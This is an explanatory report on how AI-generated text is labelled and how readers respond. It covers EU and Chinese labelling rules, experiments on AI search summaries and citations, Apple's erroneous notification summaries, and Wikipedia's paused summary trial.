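For text in a structured file such as a PDF or Word document, the code calls for both digitally signed metadata, which is stored with the file, and a watermark, which is a pattern in the text that software can detect but people can't perceive. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories may leave even the watermark out of text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), about 150 English words, because current methods often can't mark such short text reliably. A three-sentence expansion in Qlarify would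 usually fall below this limit.

Machine-readable marks do little to help someone reading a summary, because the reader would have to suspect the text and then run it through a detection tool. For plain text, where watermarks are less reliable, signatories may also let only verified experts use the tool.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, gave providers more time to add these marks if their systems were already on the market before 2 August. That extension ended on 2 December 2026, and it never applied to the duty to label text visibly.

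Deployers are responsible for the visible label, which is required on much less text. They must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the guidelines, text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and the environment, as well as scientific and cultural developments that might be publicly debated. Fantasy novels and most product descriptions need no label.

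Text is exempt from the labelling requirement if a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must address the substance of the text and include at least fact-checking. Correcting the grammar or approving the text at a glance isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), media companies that sign the code may use their existing editorial procedures to qualify.

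The exception for assistive editing applies only to the provider's duty to add machine-readable marks. A deployer who publishes text with AI-written changes can't rely on it, and has to consider whether the changes count as manipulation or whether the exception for human review applies.

Signatories to the code's second section, on visible disclosure, use a label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". For published text, the label can go above the text, near the headline or in a note at the beginning, as long as readers notice it without clicking or hovering. Signatories may label just the generated part of a text, rather than the whole. The code also encourages them to say whether AI generated or modified the content, which partly restores the distinction the first draft would have required.

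About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). On its list, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear under the section on machine-readable marks but not the one on visible labels. The Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min are among those listed under visible labels. Companies that haven't signed still have to obey the law, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover if they break it. The higher of the two is the maximum, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies.

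The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page states that these duties will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". The experiments provide limited evidence that visible labels on text will do this. The code describes the label more modestly, as information about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. By that standard, a label succeeds if readers notice and believe it, as 94.6% did in the policy experiment, even if it changes nothing else.

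The guidelines also advise chatbot providers to avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop paying attention to a notice they see all the time, and say that one prominent message before the first exchange is usually enough. For published text, however, the duty applies to each output and to every person who sees it. A news app that summarises all its articles without human review would therefore have to label every summary about a matter of public interest.

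### Where China requires the label

China began enforcing its labelling rules on 1 September 2025. They distinguish explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit labels, which providers add to a file's data. Article 4 allows providers to put a text's explicit label at an appropriate position at the beginning, middle or end (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, English translation by ETO AGORA). Providers can instead put a prominent notice in an interactive interface or around the text (HSF Kramer, *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, 2025).

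Visible labels are required on content that may cause confusion or misidentification. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, the text services covered include chatbots, and if users can save the generated content as a file, the file must include the label too. The file requirement addresses a weakness of interface notices, which disappear when someone copies or exports the text.

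China also controls the wording more closely than the EU. In 2024, before the standard was final, the legal publisher Conventus Law reported that a text label should refer both to artificial intelligence and to generation or synthesis. "AI-generated" would meet that description, but "AI" alone would not.

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that companies including the model developer DeepSeek and the social platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools to comply. The rules also prohibit tampering with labels.

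### One summary under both laws

Suppose a reading app shows a generated summary above a newspaper article about a town council's decision to close a library. The guidelines include almost the same example and require a visible label unless the exception for human review applies. The newspaper's editors approved the article, but the app generated the summary afterwards, so the exception would require someone to review the summary itself.

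Whether the label is compulsory depends on how the summary reaches the reader.

| How the app produces the summary | Does EU law require a visible label on the text? |
|---|---|
| It shows every reader the same summary, which nobody has reviewed | Yes |
| An editor checks the summary's facts, and the publisher takes editorial responsibility | No |
| A reader asks the app's chatbot for a summary that only that reader can see | No, but the app generally has to make clear that the chatbot is AI |
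| It generates a summary for the first reader who asks, then shows it to everyone else | Probably |
| It writes a different summary for each reader without being asked | Unclear |

The first three answers follow from examples and rules in the guidelines, and the fourth follows from their definition of publication, which includes text that many people read one after another. In the last case, only one person can read each summary, so one could argue that the app hasn't published any of them. But the app is also informing a large audience about the same council decision, and most of the summaries may differ by only a few words. The guidelines' example of a private summary doesn't settle this case, because it involves a reader who prompted a chatbot.

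Providers have to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, but it is unclear whether this applies to a "Summarise" button. A single request followed by a single reply can count as an interaction, which is how the button works. But the guidelines exclude translation tools and some systems whose output the user merely sees, and a summary button resembles those too. Naming the button "Summarise with AI" would probably avoid the problem.

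The summary also needs a machine-readable mark, but its form is unclear. At 120 words, the summary is probably too short for the code to require a watermark. The code would still require metadata if the summary counted as text in a structured file. The app's summary could count as either structured or plain text, because the code's glossary gives text inside HTML files, the format of web pages, as an example of the first and text shown on a website as an example of the second. If it is plain text, the code may require no mark at all, although the law's general duty to mark it applies as far as marking is technically feasible.

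Chinese law would allow the app to put its visible label before, within or after the summary, or in the interface around it. Readers don't see a label at the end until they finish the summary, and those who stop halfway never see it. EU law requires disclosure no later than a reader's first exposure to the text, so labelling summaries only at the end would risk breaking the rule. Putting "AI-generated" directly above the summary would suit both laws.

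It is less clear when a summary is likely enough to confuse people for China's duty to apply. A summary under the reporter's name, in the same type as the article, could easily pass for the reporter's work. One in a separate box under the name of the app's assistant is less likely to, but a cautious developer would label both.

### What a missing label tells the reader

EU law doesn't require a label on all AI-generated text, but readers who are used to labels may assume that a person wrote any text without one. Suppose a news site publishes 100 summaries about local politics. It uses AI to generate 50 that no one reviews, and labels them. It generates another 40 that an editor fact-checks, so they need no label, and journalists write the remaining 10. A reader who assumes that people wrote all 50 unlabeled summaries is wrong about 40 of them, or 80%.

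On that site, readers could more safely assume that someone has checked any summary without a label. That is arguably more useful to know than who wrote it, but readers can't make the same assumption elsewhere. Deployers don't have to label text they published before 2 August 2026, text on subjects outside the public interest, or a summary that only one reader can see. Some publishers will also break the rules.

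Readers can also become suspicious of text that a person wrote. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that the penalty for AI writing appears in mixed settings, where people believe that only some of the content comes from AI. On Amazon, readers can't verify who wrote a book, so they may suspect any title, including one whose author wrote every word. An app that mixes articles with generated summaries is also a mixed setting. Labelling the summaries could protect the articles' authors by showing readers which text the AI wrote, even if it didn't help anyone find an error. This works only if readers believe that the unlabelled text is the author's own, and the exception for reviewed text gives them a reason to doubt it.

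## AI summaries in search results

Google labels the generated summaries on its search pages "AI Overview", which is an origin label, and usually places them above the links to other websites. Because so many people use search engines, researchers have tested summary placement and source links on thousands of participants, while most studies of reading tools had a few dozen.

### At the top of the page or in the middle

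*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,004 adults in the United States. Each participant saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the same results and was told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 saw only the results.

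The control group had all the information that the summaries contained. One summary of the raw milk results misleads mainly by omission. It lists help with digestion and protection against allergies as benefits, but none of the harms described elsewhere on the page.

The table shows how far participants' views, measured on six-point scales, moved towards the summary's position. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

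| | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.15 | 0.26* |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 | 0.35* | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 | 0.34* | −0.03 | 0.10 |

The effects on attitudes are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. But people who saw a benefit summary differed by 0.77 points from those who saw a harm summary, although both groups had the same 12 results.

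Placing summaries at the top changed attitudes more than placing them in the middle (p = 0.02 for both kinds of summary together), but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. It may still have a small effect on intentions, since both estimates suggest one and the researchers planned the study to detect effects about twice as large.

A summary in the middle of the page was also persuasive. Splitting the average effects by position suggests that harm summaries moved attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle, and benefit summaries by about 0.45 and 0.30. On these estimates, moving a summary from the top to the middle reduces its effect by a third to a half. The other results stayed visible in both positions, whereas the ACM Digital Library showed a generated summary by default in place of the authors' abstract.

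The summary's position made no difference to how much participants trusted it or how useful they found it, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect that position did have.

Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic. The effect was 0.19 points smaller for each additional point of familiarity on a six-point scale, and 0.25 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI. The effect of harm summaries depended less on familiarity, but they also changed intentions and policy views more among people who trusted AI. Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced these ratings. If the pattern is real, summaries are most persuasive to readers who are least able to notice omissions.

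The sample page in the paper has the heading "AI Overview" above the summary, as on Google. The experiment shows that a labelled summary can change people's views, but not whether the label weakened its influence, because no group saw the same summary without the heading. Some participants may have overlooked the summary. Only people who remembered an AI summary and had read it rated its usefulness, and the published statistics imply that about 1,209 of the 1,608 who were shown one did so. Participants couldn't click on any of the results, so the study doesn't show whether links would have helped them.

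### The same answer with and without the AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the label more directly. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine searches, such as "how often do adults need vaccines". One group was told that AI had created the answers. A second group saw the same text formatted as an ordinary Google excerpt and was told that AI had not created it. Other groups saw the AI answers with links, coloured marks, ratings from other users, or an introduction to how AI Overviews work.

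Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score. The table compares four of the groups with the group that saw the plain AI answer. The p-values come from a test that repeatedly reshuffles participants among the groups.

| Version of the answer | Trust | p (trust) | Willingness to share |
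|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | 0.27 | +0.14 |
| With source links | +0.09 | 0.03 | +0.12 |
| With coloured uncertainty marks | −0.16 | below 0.01 | −0.18 |
| With an introduction to AI Overviews | −0.01 | 0.77 | +0.01 |

The AI label lowered trust by so little that the difference could be due to chance, but it made people less willing to share the answers. The introduction, which described both the benefits and the limitations of AI Overviews, had practically no effect on average. It was the same for every answer, like a standing disclaimer.

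In the answers with coloured marks, green meant that Google had found similar content online, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers added the marks by hand. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange marks than when it had both colours. Li and Aral report that both versions reduced trust, but the average reduction was only 0.16 points. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of that reduction came from the orange-only answers.

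Some loss of trust was appropriate, because the researchers used orange to mark claims that other sources contradicted. But participants rated whole answers, so it is unclear whether they doubted only the orange sentences or the surrounding text too. The factuality scores shown to IBM employees raised trust instead, perhaps because many of them had already noticed problems, whereas Google's answers probably looked sound until participants saw the orange marks.

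### Why an unopened link can raise trust

Li and Aral also tested whether the quality of the links mattered. For each participant who saw links, they picked three of seven answers at random and replaced one link in each with a faulty one. Of the seven possible replacements, five were broken links and two led to irrelevant pages. A faulty link changed trust by −0.02 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.01). The largest drop in that interval is about half of the 0.09 points that links had added.

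The paper concludes that links create trust even when they are hallucinated, but this result is narrower because the other links in each answer were still good. Participants also had to click a link to find out it was broken. They made 0.33 more clicks per page when there were links, but this figure includes clicks of every kind, so it is unclear how many people opened a source.

Two of Google's original answers were faulty, and the researchers left them out of this comparison. One was supposed to list government policies against inflation but included higher public spending and tax cuts, which tend to raise prices. It cited an article about seven ways governments fight deflation. A reader who noticed the article's subject could have caught the mistake without reading further.

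In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. The citations were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer or, for some participants, irrelevant pages picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over it.

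The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised the rating by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. An effect of 0.13 could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, although the paper concludes that even random citations increase trust.

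Participants also probably did not notice the difference between relevant and random citations. They hovered over the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). For those checks alone to explain the 0.27-point gap between the two groups' average ratings, ratings of the checked answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points (0.27 / 0.098). Checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, compared with about 8.1 for all answers with citations. Most of the gap therefore probably came from differences between the people in the two groups, or from chance.

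As some of Qlarify's users said, a link can raise trust even if readers don't open it, because they know they could check the source. Someone who invites checking usually has less to hide, and readers may also assume that others have already looked. Ding and colleagues add that a citation suggests an outside source endorses the answer. Trusting linked answers more is reasonable if the reader has found them more accurate than unlinked ones.

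### When readers look at the evidence

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but an unconvincing web address could also have lowered the rating. Each participant rated an answer only once, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Participants who came across a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers noticeably less.

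Seeing the evidence can also help readers judge whether a claim is correct. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations in a chatbot that analyses data. Each citation linked to a floating window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation, and wrong claims as less accurate. They also spotted wrong claims better with citations than with the program's code, presumably because the window was easier to understand.

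A link in a search summary usually leads to a whole web page, where the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Even people who opened a source usually accepted wrong answers from the fictional model Theta. Shorter evidence may make readers rely on the AI too little. In the study of threatened animals, three paragraphs selected by a search program made people accept fewer answers than the full article did, and Irons and colleagues found a tendency towards underreliance. The generated explanations in that study raised trust in the AI that wrote the answers, although participants trusted the explanations no more than the article or the paragraphs.

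### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. About 18% of their 68,879 different searches produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

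The 1% figure for clicks on summary sources is probably somewhat too low. Pew Research Center counted only the first three sources in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April by repeating the searches, so some people may have seen different links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adds that a phone might not show any sources until the user tapped "Show more". The same paper reports that the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the team adjusted for the length and form of the query and for individual habits. Summaries could still appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle, so these records can't establish that the summaries caused the difference.

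*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a field experiment. The 1,065 participants installed a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group of 396 used Google as normal, and the rest used its conversational AI Mode.

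For searches that triggered an AI Overview, about 42% of the total, participants averaged 0.38 clicks to other websites with the summary and 0.61 without it. They clicked through to no other website in 72% of these searches with the summary and 54% without it. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to the page or weren't sure, and the groups were equally satisfied with Google. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%, slightly more than in their first analysis.

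The reduction in clicks came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. There, participants made 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. Summaries lower down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Google chose the positions, so searches with summaries at the top may have differed in other ways, such as how easily a short answer could settle them. Xu and colleagues assigned positions at random, and summaries in the middle still changed participants' attitudes. Placing summaries lower may therefore do more to preserve visits to authors' pages than to protect readers from a one-sided summary.

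According to Agarwal and Sen's later article, links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If this means clicks in searches with a summary, it is roughly three clicks per 100 searches (0.38 × 8%). That is more than Pew's 1%, but Agarwal and Sen's participants all used desktop computers, where the links are easier to see. By comparison, Qlarify's users opened the evidence for 14.8% of expansions, but it appeared in a card that didn't take them away from the abstract.

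Clicks are an imperfect measure of how often readers check a summary. People may follow a link to buy something or read more, and they have little reason to verify a simple fact such as the boiling point of water. But if a link slightly raises every reader's trust and only 1 to 3 in 100 open it, nearly all of them trust the summary more without checking it. Summaries at the top of the page also keep people from the ordinary results, where they might have found a page that contradicts the summary.

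### Links beside the text

Google has since changed how it displays sources. In the layout Pew studied, a desktop page showed up to three sources to the right of the summary, with a button to display the rest. In May 2026, Google announced that its AI responses would place more links directly beside the text they relate to. Hovering over one of these links on a desktop computer shows a short preview of the website. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Search Now Shows More Links* reported that Google gave no rollout details for most of the new features. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says the previews are meant to encourage people to click through, and that the company is testing other link designs.

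The click rates above predate these changes. Links beside individual statements may get more use, and they show more clearly which statement each source belongs to. A preview could help readers spot an irrelevant source, as the web addresses could in Ding and colleagues' experiment. But it could equally raise trust by showing a familiar name, even if the page doesn't support the statement.

Some of the new links offer useful further reading rather than evidence for the summary. Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* gives the example of a search about cycling down the California coast. A link beside the bullet point about daily mileage may lead to a blog post with training suggestions. The post may not mention the mileage on that route, but readers used to citations could take the link as support for the figure next to it.

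Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the summaries as AI-generated and warns that "AI responses may include mistakes". This general warning is less specific than any of these links.

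## Apple's notification summaries under publishers' names

In December 2024, Apple's software wrote in an iPhone alert under the BBC's name that a murder suspect had shot himself, which the BBC had not reported. Google puts its search summaries in a separate box with its own heading, but Apple's summaries replaced publishers' alerts on the lock screen, so readers had good reason to think the publishers had written them.

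The feature is part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools released in the UK that month. It rewrites an app's alerts as a single alert. The software developer Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a small language model running on the phone, with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### The false headlines

BBC News reported in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* that Apple's summary began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" and continued with accurate items about Syria and South Korea. Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. A BBC alert from the time called Mangione a "CEO shooting suspect" and described an angry outburst outside court. If this was the alert the model condensed, the model kept the name and the shooting but connected them wrongly.

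A journalist had already posted a screenshot of a similar error in an alert from the New York Times app in November, although the BBC couldn't verify the screenshot. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* reports two more errors within hours of each other on 3 January 2025.

| False statement in Apple's summary | What the publisher had reported | Clue for a well-informed reader |
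|---|---|---|
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" (BBC News) | Probably the outburst outside court | None |
| "Netanyahu arrested" (New York Times) | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest | None |
| "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" (BBC News) | Littler had won his semi-final | The final was not until that evening |
| "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" (BBC Sport) | Apparently, a story about the gay Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva | Nadal is Spanish |

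Littler did win the final that evening, so the darts summary came true within hours. It still misrepresented the BBC's reporting, because the BBC had not announced a winner before the match. The BBC Sport summary with the error about Nadal correctly described the final as still to come. Anyone who received both summaries could have noticed the contradiction about Littler, but the only clue in either summary that the claim about Nadal was wrong was the incorrect nationality.

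### Why the alerts looked like the publisher's own

Apple's summaries kept the name and icon of the publisher's app and appeared where the publisher's own alerts would have been. Only a small symbol distinguished them from those alerts. heise online's *iOS 18.3* described it as a simple icon that indicates a summary but doesn't look like AI. Even someone who understood the symbol could have thought that the BBC had written the summary.

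Merging the alerts also left only a few words for each story, because the model had to fit several into one line, separated by semicolons. The genuine alert about Mangione had 19 words, while his part of the summary had four. News alerts are already summaries, so they contain little that a model can safely drop. The accurate items in the same line may also have made the false one more believable, especially to readers who had already seen those stories elsewhere.

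Apple pointed out that the summaries were optional. But people turn them on once in the settings and may then get one weeks later without asking for it, whereas Qlarify's readers ask for each expansion.

The BBC also had no way to correct a summary. BBC News noted that most summaries are probably unique, because each phone combines different alerts. The BBC's editors couldn't read a summary before it appeared, find out how many people had received it, or send a correction to only those people. Willison concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarize headlines without human review. Nobody can review a summary that a phone writes for one person at the moment of display, so his advice would rule out Apple's design. Publishers could instead write a short version of each alert for phones to display in a group.

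### Italics and a warning in the settings

In December 2024, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, called on Apple to remove the feature. RSF considered generative AI "too immature" to produce reliable information for the public, according to Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024). Apple did not respond formally to the BBC's concerns until 6 January 2025, when it promised an update to "further clarify" which texts were summaries. It also encouraged users to report unexpected summaries.

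RSF replied that clearer labelling "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check whether the information was true. BBC News reported a similar objection from the National Union of Journalists in *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. Apple changed its approach after a Washington Post columnist reported errors in a summary of that newspaper's alerts.

The third test version of iOS 18.3, which MacRumors described in *Everything New in iOS 18.3 Beta 3* (2025), came out on 16 January. It made four main changes:

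- Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps until a later update.
- Summaries from other apps appeared in italics on the lock screen.
- The Settings app warned that summaries "may contain errors", and a notice made clear that the feature was still in beta testing.
- Users could turn off an app's summaries directly from the lock screen, by swiping an alert and tapping "Options".

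Readers can recognize the italics as a sign of AI-written text only if they have learned what the italics mean, although 9to5Mac thought they would make this clear at a glance. Authors and publishers already use italics for titles and emphasis, and slanted type does not by itself suggest that AI wrote the text, let alone that the text may be wrong. The warning about errors could give readers this information, but it was in the Settings app, which few people have open when a notification arrives.

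If Apple had put the Mangione alert in italics, even a reader who knew what italics meant and remembered the warning could not have told from the formatting which of its three statements was false. A reader who dismissed the whole line would have rejected two true statements as well. To find the false one, the reader would have had to tap the summary and read the original alerts.

A summary of a long scientific paper can save time even if the reader checks part of it, because checking one claim takes far less time than reading the whole paper. Three news alerts take a few seconds to read, so someone who opens them to check the summary saves no time.

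The objection to italics is therefore sound when the aim is to find errors. Italics, like other origin labels, could still protect the publisher's reputation, but RSF was also concerned about the public's access to reliable information, which a change of typeface doesn't improve.

After the suspension, RSF demanded that Apple keep news summaries switched off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Human editors couldn't meet that standard either. A more reasonable test is whether the time saved justifies the errors, and here the case for suspension was strong because readers still received the alerts as the publishers had written them.

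### The return of news summaries

Apple restored the summaries in July 2025, in the fourth test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that users could accept or decline them by category, and that Apple claimed to have addressed the problems with headlines. People who turned on news summaries saw a warning in red, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

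News summaries were now in italics, with a permanent line underneath that read "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Summaries from other kinds of apps did not have this line, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. The first summary from a news app also came with two buttons, one to continue with summaries and one to turn them off.

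The permanent line is a clear improvement on the symbol, because it names the company responsible in words. It would have given a reader of the Mangione alert a reason to doubt that the BBC had written it. But the advice about errors appears when someone turns the feature on, and the line beneath each summary doesn't repeat it. Apple also asks users to "verify information", which RSF had said should not be their responsibility.

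The summaries returned to the public with the final release of iOS 26. About a month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* said its writer had seen no reports of new trouble. This is mildly encouraging, since journalists had been quick to post errors the year before. But an error becomes public only if the person who receives it notices it and shares a screenshot, so a lack of reports doesn't show how accurate the summaries are.

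Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the 2026 version, still describes notification summaries and explains how to choose which notifications to include. It doesn't give separate instructions for news apps or mention errors. It is unclear whether EU law now requires a visible label on these summaries, because each phone generates its own without the user asking.

In February 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of the model on Apple's devices. Its researchers used Apple's software for app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. They looked for social bias and did not measure how often the model produced false headlines.

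*On-Device Foundational Biases* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports a test in which the model summarised 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the character was White, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. Each summary could be accurate on its own. A reader who sees one version of one story can't detect the pattern, and a label or source link on that summary wouldn't reveal it either.

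Another test used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" (an invented example), where "she" could be either person. In 77% of 70,000 such cases, the model's summary linked the pronoun to one profession instead of preserving the ambiguity, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. The model therefore produced a stereotyped reading in about 52% of all cases (0.77 × 0.67).

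In 900 other ambiguous situations, Apple's model invented an association 15% of the time. Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third the size, did so 6% of the time, so the small size of Apple's model can't be the whole explanation. AppleInsider pointed out that the researchers made their texts ambiguous on purpose. Ordinary alerts usually contain fewer ambiguities, so the error rates for them are probably lower.

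### Error rates in AI answers about news

The false headlines became known because people posted screenshots, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. The largest systematic evidence on AI and news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. They tested how assistants answer questions about the news, which is harder than condensing an alert because an assistant has to find and cite suitable sources, while Apple's model already has the publisher's text.

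For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" They considered accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact. According to the German broadcaster DW, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

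The EBU (2025) reported significant problems in 45% of the answers. Gemini raised that average considerably, mainly because of its sourcing. The last column of the table gives an estimated average for the other three assistants, assuming that each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers.

| Answers with a significant problem | All four assistants | Gemini | Other three, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
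| Any kind | 45% | 76% | 35% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 17% |

Twenty percent of all answers had major accuracy problems, including hallucinated details and outdated information. In one case, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* gives an overall figure of 81%, which includes minor problems.

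Sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems, but they included missing sources, which don't make an answer false, as well as misleading and incorrect attributions. In their full report, the EBU and BBC are particularly concerned about answers that attribute an incorrect claim to a publisher. How common those were can't be determined from the 31% figure. In Apple's original design, news summaries appeared under the publisher's name, so any false statement in a summary was also falsely attributed to the publisher.

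The evaluators worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for readers' attention, which may have made them stricter. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the evaluators from favouring one over another, but they could still have judged all four harshly. But they knew the news well enough to find errors that ordinary readers would miss. The rates describe the assistants available in 2025, and newer models may do better.

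Assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025. When the EBU and BBC compared only the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. The EBU hoped to repeat the evaluation regularly. A comparable test of notification summaries would need a large sample of real alerts and phones' summaries of them, including accurate summaries, which people have little reason to post.

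## Wikipedia's labelled summaries and the editors who stopped them

Apple first marked its news summaries with only a small symbol and added a clear label after complaints. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, planned a label from the start. In June 2025, it was about to test generated summaries on phones. Each would be marked "unverified" and stay hidden until the reader opened it. Volunteer editors began objecting within hours of the announcement, and the Foundation paused the trial two days later.

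### Plainer text above the article

The Wikimedia Foundation intended the feature, called Simple Article Summaries, for readers who find Wikipedia's articles too long or too difficult. Its *Lecture/Web/Expériences de découverte de contenu/Résumés d'articles simples*, a partly translated version of the project page, explains that the Foundation turned to a language model because projects in which volunteers write plainer articles exist in only a few languages and require editors to write the same content twice. These projects include Simple English Wikipedia and Txikipedia, a Basque encyclopedia for children.

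On Wikipedia's Village pump (technical), a discussion page for volunteers, one editor quoted the Foundation's estimate that most American readers are comfortable with text at grade 5 level (ages 10 to 11), while most Wikipedia articles require grade 9 or higher. The first figure appears in the quotation with a note that it needs a citation.

The Wikimedia Foundation generated the summaries with Aya-23, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. Its example summary had five sentences. Each summary was in a box above the article's own introduction that was closed when the page loaded. Readers could click an arrow to see the summary and an explanation of how it had been produced. The box also had a tag reading "unverified", which Wiggers (2025) describes as yellow in *Wikipedia pauses AI-generated summaries pilot after editors protest*. The Foundation planned to change the tag to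 "verified" once editors had a way to check summaries.

### The tests that ran and the trial that didn't

Press reports confused several separate steps, which the Foundation's own pages make it possible to untangle.

| Date | Step | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | User test of a prototype | Eight people |
| 4–17 December 2024 | Summaries in a browser extension | People who had enabled the extension, on the desktop version of English Wikipedia |
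| Spring 2025 | Experiment with good and bad summaries | Outside participants recruited online |
| From 3 June 2025 | Survey about moderating summaries | A sample of logged-in users of English Wikipedia |
| 9–30 June 2025 (planned) | Trial on the mobile website | Nobody |

The Wikimedia Foundation had scheduled the trial to start with 1% of mobile readers on 9 June and expand to 10% two days later, so the pause on 4 June came before anyone had seen a summary on the mobile site. The 10% would only have been offered the feature, and would have had to opt in and open a summary to see one. The Verge's *Wikipedia halts experiment with AI-generated article summaries* incorrectly reported that the mobile trial had begun on 2 June, the day of the announcement, and Wiggers incorrectly described the June trial as one for people with the browser extension.

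In the first user test, eight people saw a summary of the introduction to Wikipedia's article on dopamine. They found it useful and easy to use. The project page reports that they had a "high level of trust" in it, but the Wikimedia Foundation's *Reading/Web/Content Discovery Experiments* calls their trust "appropriate". Whether high trust was appropriate depends on the summary's accuracy, and editors later found several faults in what was apparently the same text.

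This test also showed that the marking did not clearly distinguish the summary from the article while the box was closed. The Foundation considered this the main issue to solve before release.

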